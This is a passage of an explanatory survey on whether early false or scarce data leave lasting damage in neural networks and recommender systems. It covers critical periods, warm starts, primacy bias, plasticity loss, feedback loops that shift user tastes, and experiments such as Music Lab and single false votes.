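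Logistic regression is a simpler model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its landscape is a single bowl, so careful training ends at the same point wherever it starts. Once the false records are out of the training data, a bad start only makes training take longer. A neural network's landscape has many valleys. Early false data can lead training into one of them, and clean data may then take it to the bottom of that valley, which may not be where it would have ended with clean data from the start.

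The simplest trap involves a single unit. Many networks consist of units that output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one such unit predicts A's click rate, its sum is 0.3, and a large update after some false non-clicks pushes the sum down to −0.2, so the unit outputs zero. It would also output zero at −0.19 or −0.21, so small changes in the weights don't affect the error, and gradient descent doesn't change them. The site could show A a million times and record 600,000 clicks without changing the prediction. If the site used an average instead, A's estimate would overtake B's about 250 showings after 50 false non-clicks.

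*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) analyses such traps mathematically, covering both frozen and cloned units. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and function as one. Gradient descent can't escape the simplest of these traps, even if the data change. But a unit in a real network freezes only if its sum is negative for every input. Thousands of other units may also be able to compensate for it, so only experiments can show how much a bad start harms a whole network.

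### Blurred pictures first

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to sort CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into ten classes. The networks first saw only blurred pictures, made by shrinking each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained on sharp pictures for 160 epochs, or passes through the whole set, the same amount of clean training as the comparison network received.

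If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made up to three times as many errors as the comparison network. A 40-epoch stretch of blur did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none later in training. Achille and colleagues called this early phase a critical period, by analogy with kittens whose sight never fully develops if one eye stays covered in early life. They concluded that no amount of further training could undo the damage.

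The damage depended on the kind of error. Networks recovered quickly if they started with upside-down pictures or with swapped labels, such as every cat being labeled a truck. Starting with pure noise did less harm than starting with blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about pictures, whereas blurred pictures lead the network to learn, wrongly, that pictures have no fine detail.

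A false click is a wrong label, so the swapped labels are the closest match to corrupted feedback. The network recovered from them, but they were consistently wrong, so it could still learn to tell cats from trucks. Labels that are wrong at random may do more lasting harm. *FIRE* (2026) lists noisy labels and small first datasets among the known reasons networks trained in stages do worse on new data.

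The conclusion that the damage is permanent has not held up well. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the harm from blur in an 18-layer network. When the learning rate was then raised back to its starting value at the switch to sharp pictures, nearly all the damage disappeared.

A short calculation shows why this could work. In Pawlak's setup, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% every epoch. From epoch t onwards, the rates for all remaining epochs add up to

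(0.1 / 0.03) × 0.97<sup>t</sup>,

even if training never stops. After 140 blurred epochs, that sum is only 1.4% of what a new network gets. If the gradients are of similar size, the network can't move far enough to correct its mistakes, however many sharp pictures it sees.

Achille and colleagues had argued against this explanation because they also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. But a constant rate can be too small from the beginning. When the blur had ended after 20 or 40 epochs and Pawlak restarted training at 0.001, a hundredth of the original rate, the network recovered less well than it did without a restart. Higher restart rates led to better recovery.

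Pawlak also found that when only some classes started with corrupted pictures, the network later confused those classes with others. Its overall accuracy could remain high, so the damage was harder to notice, and raising the learning rate did less to repair it. This result is less reassuring for recommenders, where a fault often affects only some items.

### When the early data are accurate but few

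A company that receives new data every day can continue training from yesterday's weights, which engineers call a warm start, or begin again from random ones. A warm start seems the obvious choice because most of the data are the same as yesterday's. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained models on a random half of a picture collection and then on the whole collection, and compared them with models trained on the whole collection from random weights.

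| Pictures | Model | Accuracy from a fresh start | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18-layer network | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Nothing was wrong with the first half of the pictures. The 18-layer networks fitted their CIFAR-10 training pictures equally well from a warm or a fresh start, and differed only on pictures they hadn't seen. Logistic regression suffered no significant damage, as one would expect when the loss has a single minimum. When pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between warm and fresh starts widened as the training set grew.

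Pawlak found that starting with 1,000 clean pictures, 2% of the collection, damaged the final network more than starting with any of the corrupted versions. Resetting the learning rate removed that damage completely. Ash and Adams had also found learning rates that closed the gap, but networks trained at those rates took as long to train as new ones and seemed to have forgotten what they learned in the first round.

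"On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training" proposes a remedy called "shrink and perturb", which keeps some of the benefit of earlier training. Before each new round, it multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. In one experiment, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch and took much less time.

Shrinking the weights makes a network less confident without changing its top prediction, at least in a simple network built from the units described earlier, with no constant terms. Suppose such a network has three layers and scores "click" four points above "no click", which gives a click probability of 98%. Multiplying the weights in all three layers by 0.6 multiplies the difference by 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 0.216, and the probability falls to 70%. Familiar records now produce larger errors, so their influence on training is no longer much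 smaller than that of new records.

Recent work confirms both the damage from early training and the benefit of shrink and perturb. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found that continuing to train was slower and less accurate than retraining from scratch, while continuing with shrink and perturb did better than either. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on large weights removed the damage in most small networks but gave no advantage in a larger one. Shrink and perturb worked well in the larger network, as did resetting only the last layer.

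### Too much training on the first few records

Reinforcement learning is closer to a recommender than picture sorting is, because the program's own choices determine what data it gets. The program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 records, updated its networks 100,000 times on those records alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent hadn't recovered after almost a million new records.

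The agent might have failed because it ran badly and so never saw good running, just as a greedy learner never sees item A's real clicks. To test this, the researchers took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates for every new record, and gave its data to an agent with new, random weights. The new agent quickly learned to run well, so the data had contained good evidence that the first agent's networks were unable to learn from.

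The remedy was to periodically reset the last few layers of each network, or the whole network if it was small, and keep the stored records. This raised typical scores for two methods of controlling simulated robots, from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Also deleting the stored records made results much worse. The records in these experiments were genuine, though, and a network that is reset and then retrained on a log full of false clicks will learn the same error again.

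Even genuine old records can have too much influence, because a record that has been stored longer has had more chances to be used. Suppose that after each new record arrives, the system draws one stored record at random and trains on it. By step T, it has used the record from step s about ln(T/s) times on average. After a million steps, it has used record 100 about 9.2 times on average and record 500,000 about 0.7 times.

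*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) argues that, for this reason, resets alone are not enough, and it gives old records less weight. Its supporting experiment is small, with four agents on two tasks. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) calls resets drastic, notes that nobody fully understands why they work, and points to gentler methods that also allow many updates per record.

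### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning, even without a bad start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of equally difficult tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a linear model, and with some learning rates it did worse.

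In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk on a floor that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, it was failing every time. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they rarely produced an output.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one every 200 updates. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb existing predictions, and it can't be replaced until a grace period has passed. With this change and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that, in a similar task, the share of dormant units stayed nearly flat over 400 million steps with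 this method but rose steadily under ordinary training.

Larger networks seem to have the same problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) concludes that size delays plasticity loss in language models, often for a long time, but doesn't prevent it.

The speed of a change in the data may matter more than its size. Dohare and colleagues switched abruptly between unrelated tasks, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) proves that a network can keep up with changes of any total size if each step is small enough, provided the loss landscape is smooth and bowl-shaped around each low point. With small steps, the old low point still lies in the valley that leads to the new one. Users' tastes mostly drift gradually, but a logging fault changes the data suddenly when it begins and again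 when engineers fix it.

### When later data erase earlier data

Networks also have the opposite weakness, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data ruins what a network learned from old data. An operator would welcome this if the early data were bad, but it can also happen when all the data are accurate. If a music service trained its network only on summer listening, for example, the network's predictions for Christmas songs could deteriorate by December. Predictions for different songs depend on the same weights, and training on summer data changes those weights without preserving the Christmas predictions.

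Whether early or late data have more influence depends largely on whether the early records stay in the training set. In the warm-start and reinforcement learning experiments, the networks kept training on the early records. In a system that uses each record only once, old records lose influence quickly if the updates are large. For example, if an estimate moves 1% of the way towards each new record, an old record has less than 1% of its original influence after 500 more records.

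Step size is the other main factor, and what counts is its size relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, treat critical periods, warm-start damage and primacy bias as the same phenomenon. Many modern networks rescale their internal signals, so tripling all the weights changes nothing in the output. It does shrink the effective learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is

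η / ‖θ‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ the overall size of the weights. Tripling the weights cuts the effective rate to a ninth. With Adam, a popular method that standardises the size of each step, the effective rate falls to a third. Weights tend to grow during training, so a network can slowly stop learning although nobody has changed its settings.

Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their original size after each training step and occasionally raise the learning rate, on a schedule or when a jump in the error suggests the data have changed. This helped networks overwrite features they had learned from early data. The increase has to be temporary because a network can't make the fine adjustments needed for accurate predictions while the learning rate is high.

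A network can forget and lose plasticity at the same time. It may no longer reproduce the false clicks it was trained on but still be slow to learn from true ones, so a recommender that no longer shows an old fault may not have fully recovered from it.

### What carries over to recommenders

Catastrophic forgetting can't erase an error from item A's embedding if the system has stopped showing A, because normally only records about A change that embedding. The remedies for lost plasticity don't add new records about A either. Monolith deletes inactive embeddings, which might help by accident. If nobody encounters A for long enough, its damaged embedding is deleted, and A would get a new one if it returned.

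How often a system trains on each record also matters. The robot agent that never recovered made 1,000 updates for every early record. A recommender that trains on events as they stream in typically uses each one about once, so it is much less likely to overfit to its first few. It could still gradually lose plasticity. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a collection of handwritten digits in turn, scrambling the pixels differently for each version and using each image only once per version. Accuracy rose at first and then declined steadily. The network had processed 48 million images by the end. A platform with a billion showings a day would reach that number in about 70 minutes, but its data wouldn't turn into an unrelated problem every 60,000 records.

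Many click models use AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent whose steps shrink as data accumulate. For each weight, it divides the step by the square root of the running total of squared gradients. If the gradients stay about the same size, the step after 10,000 records is a tenth of the step after 100. Ten false records therefore move a new item's embedding a long way, but the embedding can move back almost as fast if the system shows the item again. Shared weights, which nearly every record updates, move much more slowly.

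AdaGrad can also prolong the effects of a fault. Suppose the fault produces 1,000 records with gradients ten times the normal size. They add as much to AdaGrad's running total of squared gradients as 100,000 normal records. After the next 100,000 normal records, the steps are still 29% smaller than they would have been without the fault, even if the predictions look normal again. Adam has a related but shorter-lived weakness. *SingularClip* (2026) notes that Adam's moving averages can reflect older data that contradict what the network now needs to learn.

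Some systems limit how long errors can last by periodically restarting training. The advertising model in *Efficient Transfer Learning Framework for Cross-Domain Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) starts each day from a separate pretrained model and trains on the last month's advertising data, so mistakes in yesterday's advertising weights don't carry over to today's. False records from the past month still affect the result, as do any errors in the pretrained model.

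### Few direct tests

The clearest test of warm starts in click prediction is *Field-aware Factorization Machines in a Real-world Online Advertising System* (Juan, Lefortier and Chapelle, 2017), from the advertising company Criteo. The model learns lists of numbers for features of users and advertisements, and multiplies them together to predict clicks. It is simpler than a deep network, but its error landscape isn't a single bowl either. Different random starting weights changed the main accuracy measure by only about 0.05%.

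Warm starts did matter in a test on a public dataset of Criteo's advertising records. The researchers divided the records into 90 consecutive blocks. At each step, they trained a model on 44 blocks, used the next block to decide when to stop, and tested on the one after that, then moved forward by one block. When each new model started from the previous one's final weights, its predictions got steadily worse compared with those of models that started afresh. Consecutive training sets shared 43 of their 44 blocks, so a record could go through 44 rounds of training, and the model overfitted to old data.

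The solution was to start each new model from a copy of the previous one saved one epoch before it reached its best result. The damage disappeared, and the lead over models trained from scratch grew as the experiment continued. After enough steps, a model trained on four blocks at a time beat models trained from scratch on 44. This method also cut total training time from 20.6 hours to 0.9.

Juan and colleagues also tried training on only the newest block, which is closest to how a continuously updated recommender works. Predictions were usually better than after training from scratch on 44 blocks, but they were worse at one point, and the researchers warned that such a model depends heavily on the quality of each small block. In this test, the harm came from training repeatedly on old records, and continuing from old weights otherwise helped. None of the records were deliberately false,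 and the researchers left deep networks to future work.

Other evidence from click prediction favours continuing to train a model over restarting it. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) reports that gradual updates were more accurate and safer than automatic retraining from scratch. A model retrained on data that include a public holiday, for example, may learn habits that people don't have on other days. Online training also beat batch training in the ByteDance comparison by Liu and colleagues. But that comparison lasted only a week, which is too short to rule out a slow loss of plasticity, and it didn't include a network with a corrupted start.

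Recommender researchers discuss the balance between stability and plasticity, and Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, point out that the balance may need to differ from user to user. But *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) notes that earlier work tried to add plasticity without measuring it. *TRACER* (2026) measures it by comparing how well an enhanced model and a plain one rank items in the newest block of data. Both models have been through the same sequence of training, so the comparison wouldn't show whether both had become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues could detect this loss in one of their image experiments because they also trained a network from scratch on the same data.

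## When the recommendations change the users or the catalogue

The results so far assume that users' tastes stay the same whatever the site shows them, so accurate records about item A always count in A's favour. If people grow to like what they see often, those records may not favour A. Recommendations based on an early error could change users' tastes to match the error, and then even a recommender that learns perfectly from new data couldn't correct it.

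Suppose familiarity adds up to 15 percentage points to an item's click rate, in proportion to the item's share of all showings. Without it, A's rate is 60% and B's is 50%, as before. If the site shows only A, A's rate rises to 75% and B's stays at 50%. If the site shows only B, B's rate rises to 65% and A's stays at 60%. In both cases the item being shown has the higher rate, so a site that picks the item with the higher rate never switches.

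Now suppose a fault hides A for long enough that users get used to B. After engineers fix the fault, the records are accurate and show B five points ahead. The third premise of the permanence claim was that later data never contradict the error, and here they even support it. Exploration measures A's current rate, but not the 75% that A would reach if users saw it regularly. If 10% of showings are random, B gets 95% of them overall, and its rate is about 64%, against 61% for A. B leads whenever it has more than five-sixths of the showings, so more than a third of showings would have to be random before A overtook it.

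The site can still repair this by deliberately showing A until tastes adjust. Clicks per hundred showings would first drop from 65 to 60 and only later rise to 75, so a short A/B test would measure only the drop.

### What recovery would mean

Once the fault ends, the new log entries are accurate, because users actually do click more on B. If recovery means accurate prediction, the site has recovered completely.

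The recommender hasn't recovered if recovery means a return to users' old tastes. A better comparison is with the tastes they would have developed without the fault, because A's rate would then have risen from 60% to 75%. Nobody can observe those tastes directly, but an operator might estimate them from similar users the fault didn't affect.

A change of taste isn't necessarily harmful. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) gives the example of someone who discovers a new favourite album through a music service. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who is merely curious about objectionable videos, is shown more and more of them, and ends up seeking them out. The listener would probably endorse the change and the viewer might not, but the system logs many clicks from both.

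An operator who cares what users would endorse therefore needs other evidence, such as users' answers when asked. Lankireddy and colleagues point to Franklin and colleagues (2022), who sort preference changes into types and discuss which are permissible. They also cite a theoretical result by Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in which users get very little real benefit from a platform that treats engagement as a measure of what is good for them.

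### One stable point or two

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse models whose predictions change the data that engineers later train them on. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model again. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point, whatever the start, if

ε < γ / β.

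Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters shift by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the training error, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change. For an average estimated by least squares, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This means that changing the estimate by one point must change the true average by less than one point.

In the familiarity example, let d be B's estimated lead over A in percentage points, and s be B's share of showings. Once tastes have adjusted, B's true lead is 30s − 25. Suppose the site gives B half of its showings when d is zero and two percentage points more for each point of lead. Then s = 0.5 + 0.02d, and the true lead at the next retraining is 0.6d − 10, so ε is 0.6. If a fault makes B appear 25 points ahead, the next three retrainings put the lead at 5, −7 and −14 points. The lead eventually settles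 at −25, where the site shows only A.

A site that always shows the leader doesn't meet the condition, because B's share jumps from 0% to 100% as d passes zero, so ε has no upper limit. Any positive d produces a true lead of 5 points, and any negative d produces a true lead of −25. Both points are stable, and the starting estimate determines which one the site reaches. The site gets 65 clicks per hundred showings at one point and 75 at the other, so a stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one.

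Kalimeris and colleagues note that many real recommenders don't meet the requirements of this kind of theory. Their own analysis, like several others, deals with users whose tastes never stabilize.

### Tastes that run away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item by a number μ with no upper or lower limit. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e<sup>−μ</sup>), so an interest of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. In the paper's simulations, a click typically raises the interest by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same step. Above zero, a click is more likely than not, so the interest tends to rise, which makes further clicks more likely. Below zero, it tends to fall.

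They call interests strongly degenerate if

‖μ<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>‖ → ∞ with probability 1,

meaning that the distance from the starting interests grows without limit and stays large. Under weak degeneracy, the distance passes every limit at some point but may shrink again in between. Jiang and colleagues prove that self-reinforcing interests of this kind are strongly degenerate for any item that the system keeps showing for ever.

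Early bad data can decide which of a user's interests grows. Suppose a user's click rate is 60% for A and 55% for B, each click raises the interest by 0.01 and each non-click lowers it by 0.01, and a fault makes the system show only B. A's rate stays at 60% because the user never sees it. On the average path, B's rate reaches 60% after about 140 showings, and after that a system is right to rank B first. B's rate reaches 95% after about 600 showings. Without the fault, A would have reached 95% after about 460, so in the long run the user clicks about as often either way, but on different things.

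More accurate recommendations make users' interests drift faster. Jiang and colleagues simulated recommenders that showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, and showed the five items that interested the user most, shifted those interests faster than Thompson sampling or UCB did. Even random recommendations shifted them, though most slowly. Adding a little noise to the accurate recommender sped up the drift, because the noise uncovered items in which the user's interest could grow faster. Adding more noise slowed it down. In this model, exploration therefore at best slows the drift, whereas with fixed tastes it leads to the right answer.

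A growing catalogue can stop the drift. If the number of items is fixed, the system has to show at least one item an unlimited number of times. If the catalogue grows in proportion to the number of showings, the system can cap how often a user sees any item. In the simulations, random recommendations stopped the drift even with slower growth, and UCB nearly stopped it. Thompson sampling needed five new items per step, as many as it showed. With the recommenders that had perfect knowledge, the drift continued at every growth rate tested because they kept choosing the same favourites.

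Kalimeris and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, when someone who has learned to like horror is already inclined to like a new horror film. In their own model, the system describes each film by a list of features and each user by a matching list of weights, and uses the weighted sum to predict whether the user will like the film. The user's true chance of liking it is always further from 50% than the prediction. For a moderately impressionable user, a predicted chance of 62% corresponds to a true chance of 79%, and a predicted 38% to a true 21%.

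Training then moves the prediction towards 79%, and the true rate rises further. The system is at rest only when all the user's weights are zero and every prediction is 50%, and any departure from that point grows. If the features are uncorrelated across films, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that every score keeps growing in size and never changes sign. If false records push a film's score below zero, it stays there. The proof covers only the average update, so chance could still bring a score back above zero if it is close to zero.

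This permanence follows from the strong assumption that users have no independent taste to return to, because the model defines a user's liking as a departure from the system's own estimate. If the system wrongly predicts that someone dislikes horror, that person immediately starts to dislike it. Slower updating reduced the narrowing in the simulations, but a network with a bad start may need faster updating to recover, so an operator with both problems may not be able to fix them with one update speed.

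These results would reverse if users got bored with what they were shown. In a simpler version of Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest μ becomes (1 + k)μ + b after each showing. If k is positive, interest that starts above −b/k keeps rising, and interest that starts below it keeps falling. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of a song, interest settles at −b/k wherever it starts, so showing B too often does no lasting damage to taste.

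Random changes of mood are not enough to prevent a runaway. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, prove that the interest still grows without limit under noise that averages out to zero, once the system has settled on a fixed set of items. Occasional resets of interest do limit it, for example when a user has finished decorating and stops caring about paint. If each showing has a probability q of replacing the interest with a fresh random value, the average interest stays below

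δ × (1/q − 1),

where δ is the average step. With δ at 0.005, as in their simulations, a reset about once in a hundred showings keeps the average interest below about 0.5, which corresponds to a click rate of 62%. With a reset once in a thousand showings, the limit is about 5, or 99%, which is hardly a limit at all. Each full reset also removes any trace of a false start from the user's taste. Khritankov and Pilkevich did not estimate q from real users, so nobody can say from their work which case is more realistic.

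### Convergence without any change of taste

Users' behaviour can converge even if their tastes don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item they hadn't chosen before, based on their own nearly complete knowledge of what they would enjoy and on how high the system had ranked each item.

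When the system trained only once, similar users' choices briefly overlapped more than they would have under ideal recommendations, and then the excess disappeared. When it retrained after every step on data it had influenced, the excess overlap kept growing under every method except random recommendation, with no matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less out of the system than they could have tended to be those whose choices had converged most. With fixed tastes, these users would in principle still benefit from better recommendations.

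Burghardt and Lerman (2022) address the question of early data more directly in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*. They simulated 4,000 users with fixed probabilities of choosing each of 200 items, and started the recommender with a random 0.1% of the possible records, about four per item. They repeated the simulation with different starting records. Under greedy recommendation, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Mixing in random items made the runs agree more closely with each other and with users' true tastes, and users also chose more of what they saw. The problem was a lack of data, which exploration can fix. The comparison comes from halfway through the simulation. By the end, every user has seen every item once, so the simulation can't show whether the differences would have lasted.

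*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) questions whether recommendations broaden each person's consumption but concentrate total demand, as they did in the simulated online shop mentioned earlier. The researchers started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, then simulated two years with eight recommenders retrained every month. Users followed the recommendations between 0% and 100% of the time.

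At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. Over time, however, each user's consumption became less even at every level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but it also happened at 0% reliance, where recommendations don't affect anyone's choices, so the simulated users' own habits must explain at least part of the decline. When users choose alone, 40% of the items they consider are personal favourites and another 40% are current hits, which makes repetition likely.

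Total demand depended on the recommender and the market. On Amazon, one method raised the Gini coefficient of sales across items from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance. A coefficient of 0 means equal sales, and 1 means a single item gets all the sales. On Last.fm, demand changed much less.

These simulations disagree partly because they measure different things. Chaney and colleagues measure how much a user's choices overlap with another user's, in a model where users can't choose the same item twice. Barlacchi and colleagues allow repeat purchases, such as coffee every week, and measure how much users repeat themselves as well as how much they overlap. Neither simulation lets users come to enjoy something because the system showed it to them, so neither can test whether a wrong prediction about a user's taste becomes correct.

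### Whether real tastes move this way

Field studies mostly record what people do, and their results conflict. Barlacchi and colleagues summarise some experiments in which recommendations widen individual exploration and others in which they narrow what people listen to. Guess and colleagues (2023) found no short-term effect on political attitudes, which are closer to tastes than clicks are. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in which both the recommendations and the films that users engaged with became narrower over time. This could mean that users' tastes changed, or that the system learned their fixed tastes more precisely.

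Kalimeris and colleagues report a live test on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos over a week. For 37,000 of these users, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and they compared this group with an equally large one over three weeks. The treated users saw fewer and fewer borderline videos, and their total interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

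The paper presents this as support for acting against amplification, but it is weak evidence that amplification had changed anyone's taste. If these users had come to prefer borderline videos, showing fewer of them should have reduced their interactions. Their interactions rose, which suggests that the system had been overestimating their interest, though three weeks might also be long enough for some tastes to move back. A better test would promote some items to randomly chosen users, stop the promotion, and later check whether those users still chose the items more often than other users who had the same options.

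The size and direction of the effect remain open until such evidence exists. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a milder case than runaway feedback, in which recommendations shift users' tastes towards what is recommended while the system treats tastes as fixed. Under some conditions the system still learns what the population likes, but systems that explore less can polarise users.

### Users who leave and items that disappear

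A recommender's wrong estimate of what its users like can also become correct, because the users it serves badly leave. Suppose half of a site's users like only A and half like only B, and a fault hides A for four weeks. If 10% of the remaining A fans leave each week and the B fans stay, about a third of the A fans will be gone when the fault ends, and they will make up only about 40% of the audience. An accurate model will then rank B first for a visitor with no history. No user's taste has changed, but resetting the model won't bring back the users who left.

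Items can drop out as well. In the simulation by Zeng and colleagues, every user repeatedly replaces their oldest film with one of 20 recommendations. The starting data come from MovieLens, where inequality in film popularity was 0.67 on the Gini scale. A setting that favours popular films raised it to 0.88, and one that favours obscure films lowered it to 0.31. Switching to the obscure setting couldn't fully undo the effects of a period on the popular one, partly because films that had lost their last viewer had no records left, so the system couldn't recommend them.

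In that simulation, the lost films still exist, and an operator could put them back on the list. In a real market, a shop may stop stocking a product and a musician may stop recording. Barlacchi and colleagues found that, under the method that concentrated Amazon sales most, raising users' reliance on recommendations from 20% to 80% increased simulated purchases of coffee by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86%. Their simulation keeps the outlets in the catalogue, but a real seller might drop them after such a fall in sales.

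A creator can survive a fault if their savings last until the recommender recovers. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, item A needed 25 million showings to recover. A service with a million showings a day reaches that in 25 days, but one with 100,000 a day needs more than eight months. A musician who can go three months without an audience would survive the fault on the larger service and quit on the smaller one. Once she has withdrawn her songs, the smaller service can no longer test them on listeners, and even a perfect estimate of how much people would have liked them wouldn't let it recommend them.

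Bad data can also affect which works get made. Chaney and colleagues point out that companies such as Amazon and Netflix use data on what people watch to decide what to produce. If false records made a genre look unpopular, a studio might turn down a series in that genre. Correcting the records afterwards would improve the studio's later choices, but the series it turned down would still be missing from the catalogue.

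## Experiments that planted false popularity

The simulations in the last section had to assume how people react to what a system shows them. Researchers have also measured these reactions directly by showing real people false popularity numbers. Most of these experiments used a chart that counts how often earlier users chose each item, which is about the simplest kind of recommender. The counts are its learned preferences, and a few false votes or downloads corrupt them.

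A chart's order influences which items people notice, and its numbers influence which ones they think are good. In the urn models, whether a false lead fades, persists or grows depends on how strongly each choice favours the leader. These experiments give some idea of how strong that effect is in practice.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly placed each of the others in one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero and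 the researchers planted no false counts, so only chance could make the worlds differ.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. The songs appeared first in a grid in random order, then in a single list with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than chance would explain. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with a very different group of participants.

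These worlds still differed when the experiments ended, but they might not have stayed different. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the data, splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. He correlated each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking by people who saw no download counts, which served as the measure of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were in the same order.

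In the grid experiment, the average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78. A group of the same size that saw no counts would have scored 0.79 in the later half, so the early accidents had almost no lasting effect. Recovery was less complete in the ordered list, which is closer to a recommender. The average there rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75. In one list world, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and the song that came first in every other world trailed a less popular one in both halves. Van de Rijt says nobody can tell whether this was a real exception or noise.

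### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, planted a much larger error in a music market with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the chart in two worlds. The most and least downloaded songs swapped positions and download counts, as did the second and 47th songs, and so on down the list. All later downloads counted normally.

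For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because people downloaded the promoted songs more than they otherwise would have. But the very best songs recovered over time, so the market didn't keep its inverted order. Participants also downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because they tried a few songs near the top and downloaded the ones they liked, and the songs there were now worse.

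In Van de Rijt's reanalysis, recovery from the inversion differed between the two worlds. Among the second half of participants to arrive after the inversion, the original top song beat the original bottom song by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other. Twenty of the 24 swaps had promoted the worse of the two songs. In all 20, the worse song's lead shrank in both worlds, and in most, the better song had already received more new downloads.

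The two papers don't really contradict each other. Salganik and Watts found that false counts changed what people downloaded, and Van de Rijt found that the false leads were shrinking. He concedes that the experiment ended while they were still shrinking, so some might have levelled off instead of disappearing if it had run longer.

### One false vote

A much smaller error can also have a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave some new comments a single false up-vote, gave others a single false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment included 101,281 comments, according to the MIT News article *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

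After a false up-vote, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote the comment up. The comment ended up with a 25% higher rating on average and was 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. False down-votes had no such lasting effect. Some readers followed them, but others voted the comment up to correct what they saw as an unfair vote. *Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, *Science*, 2013) reports that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. It also reports little sign that false votes attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

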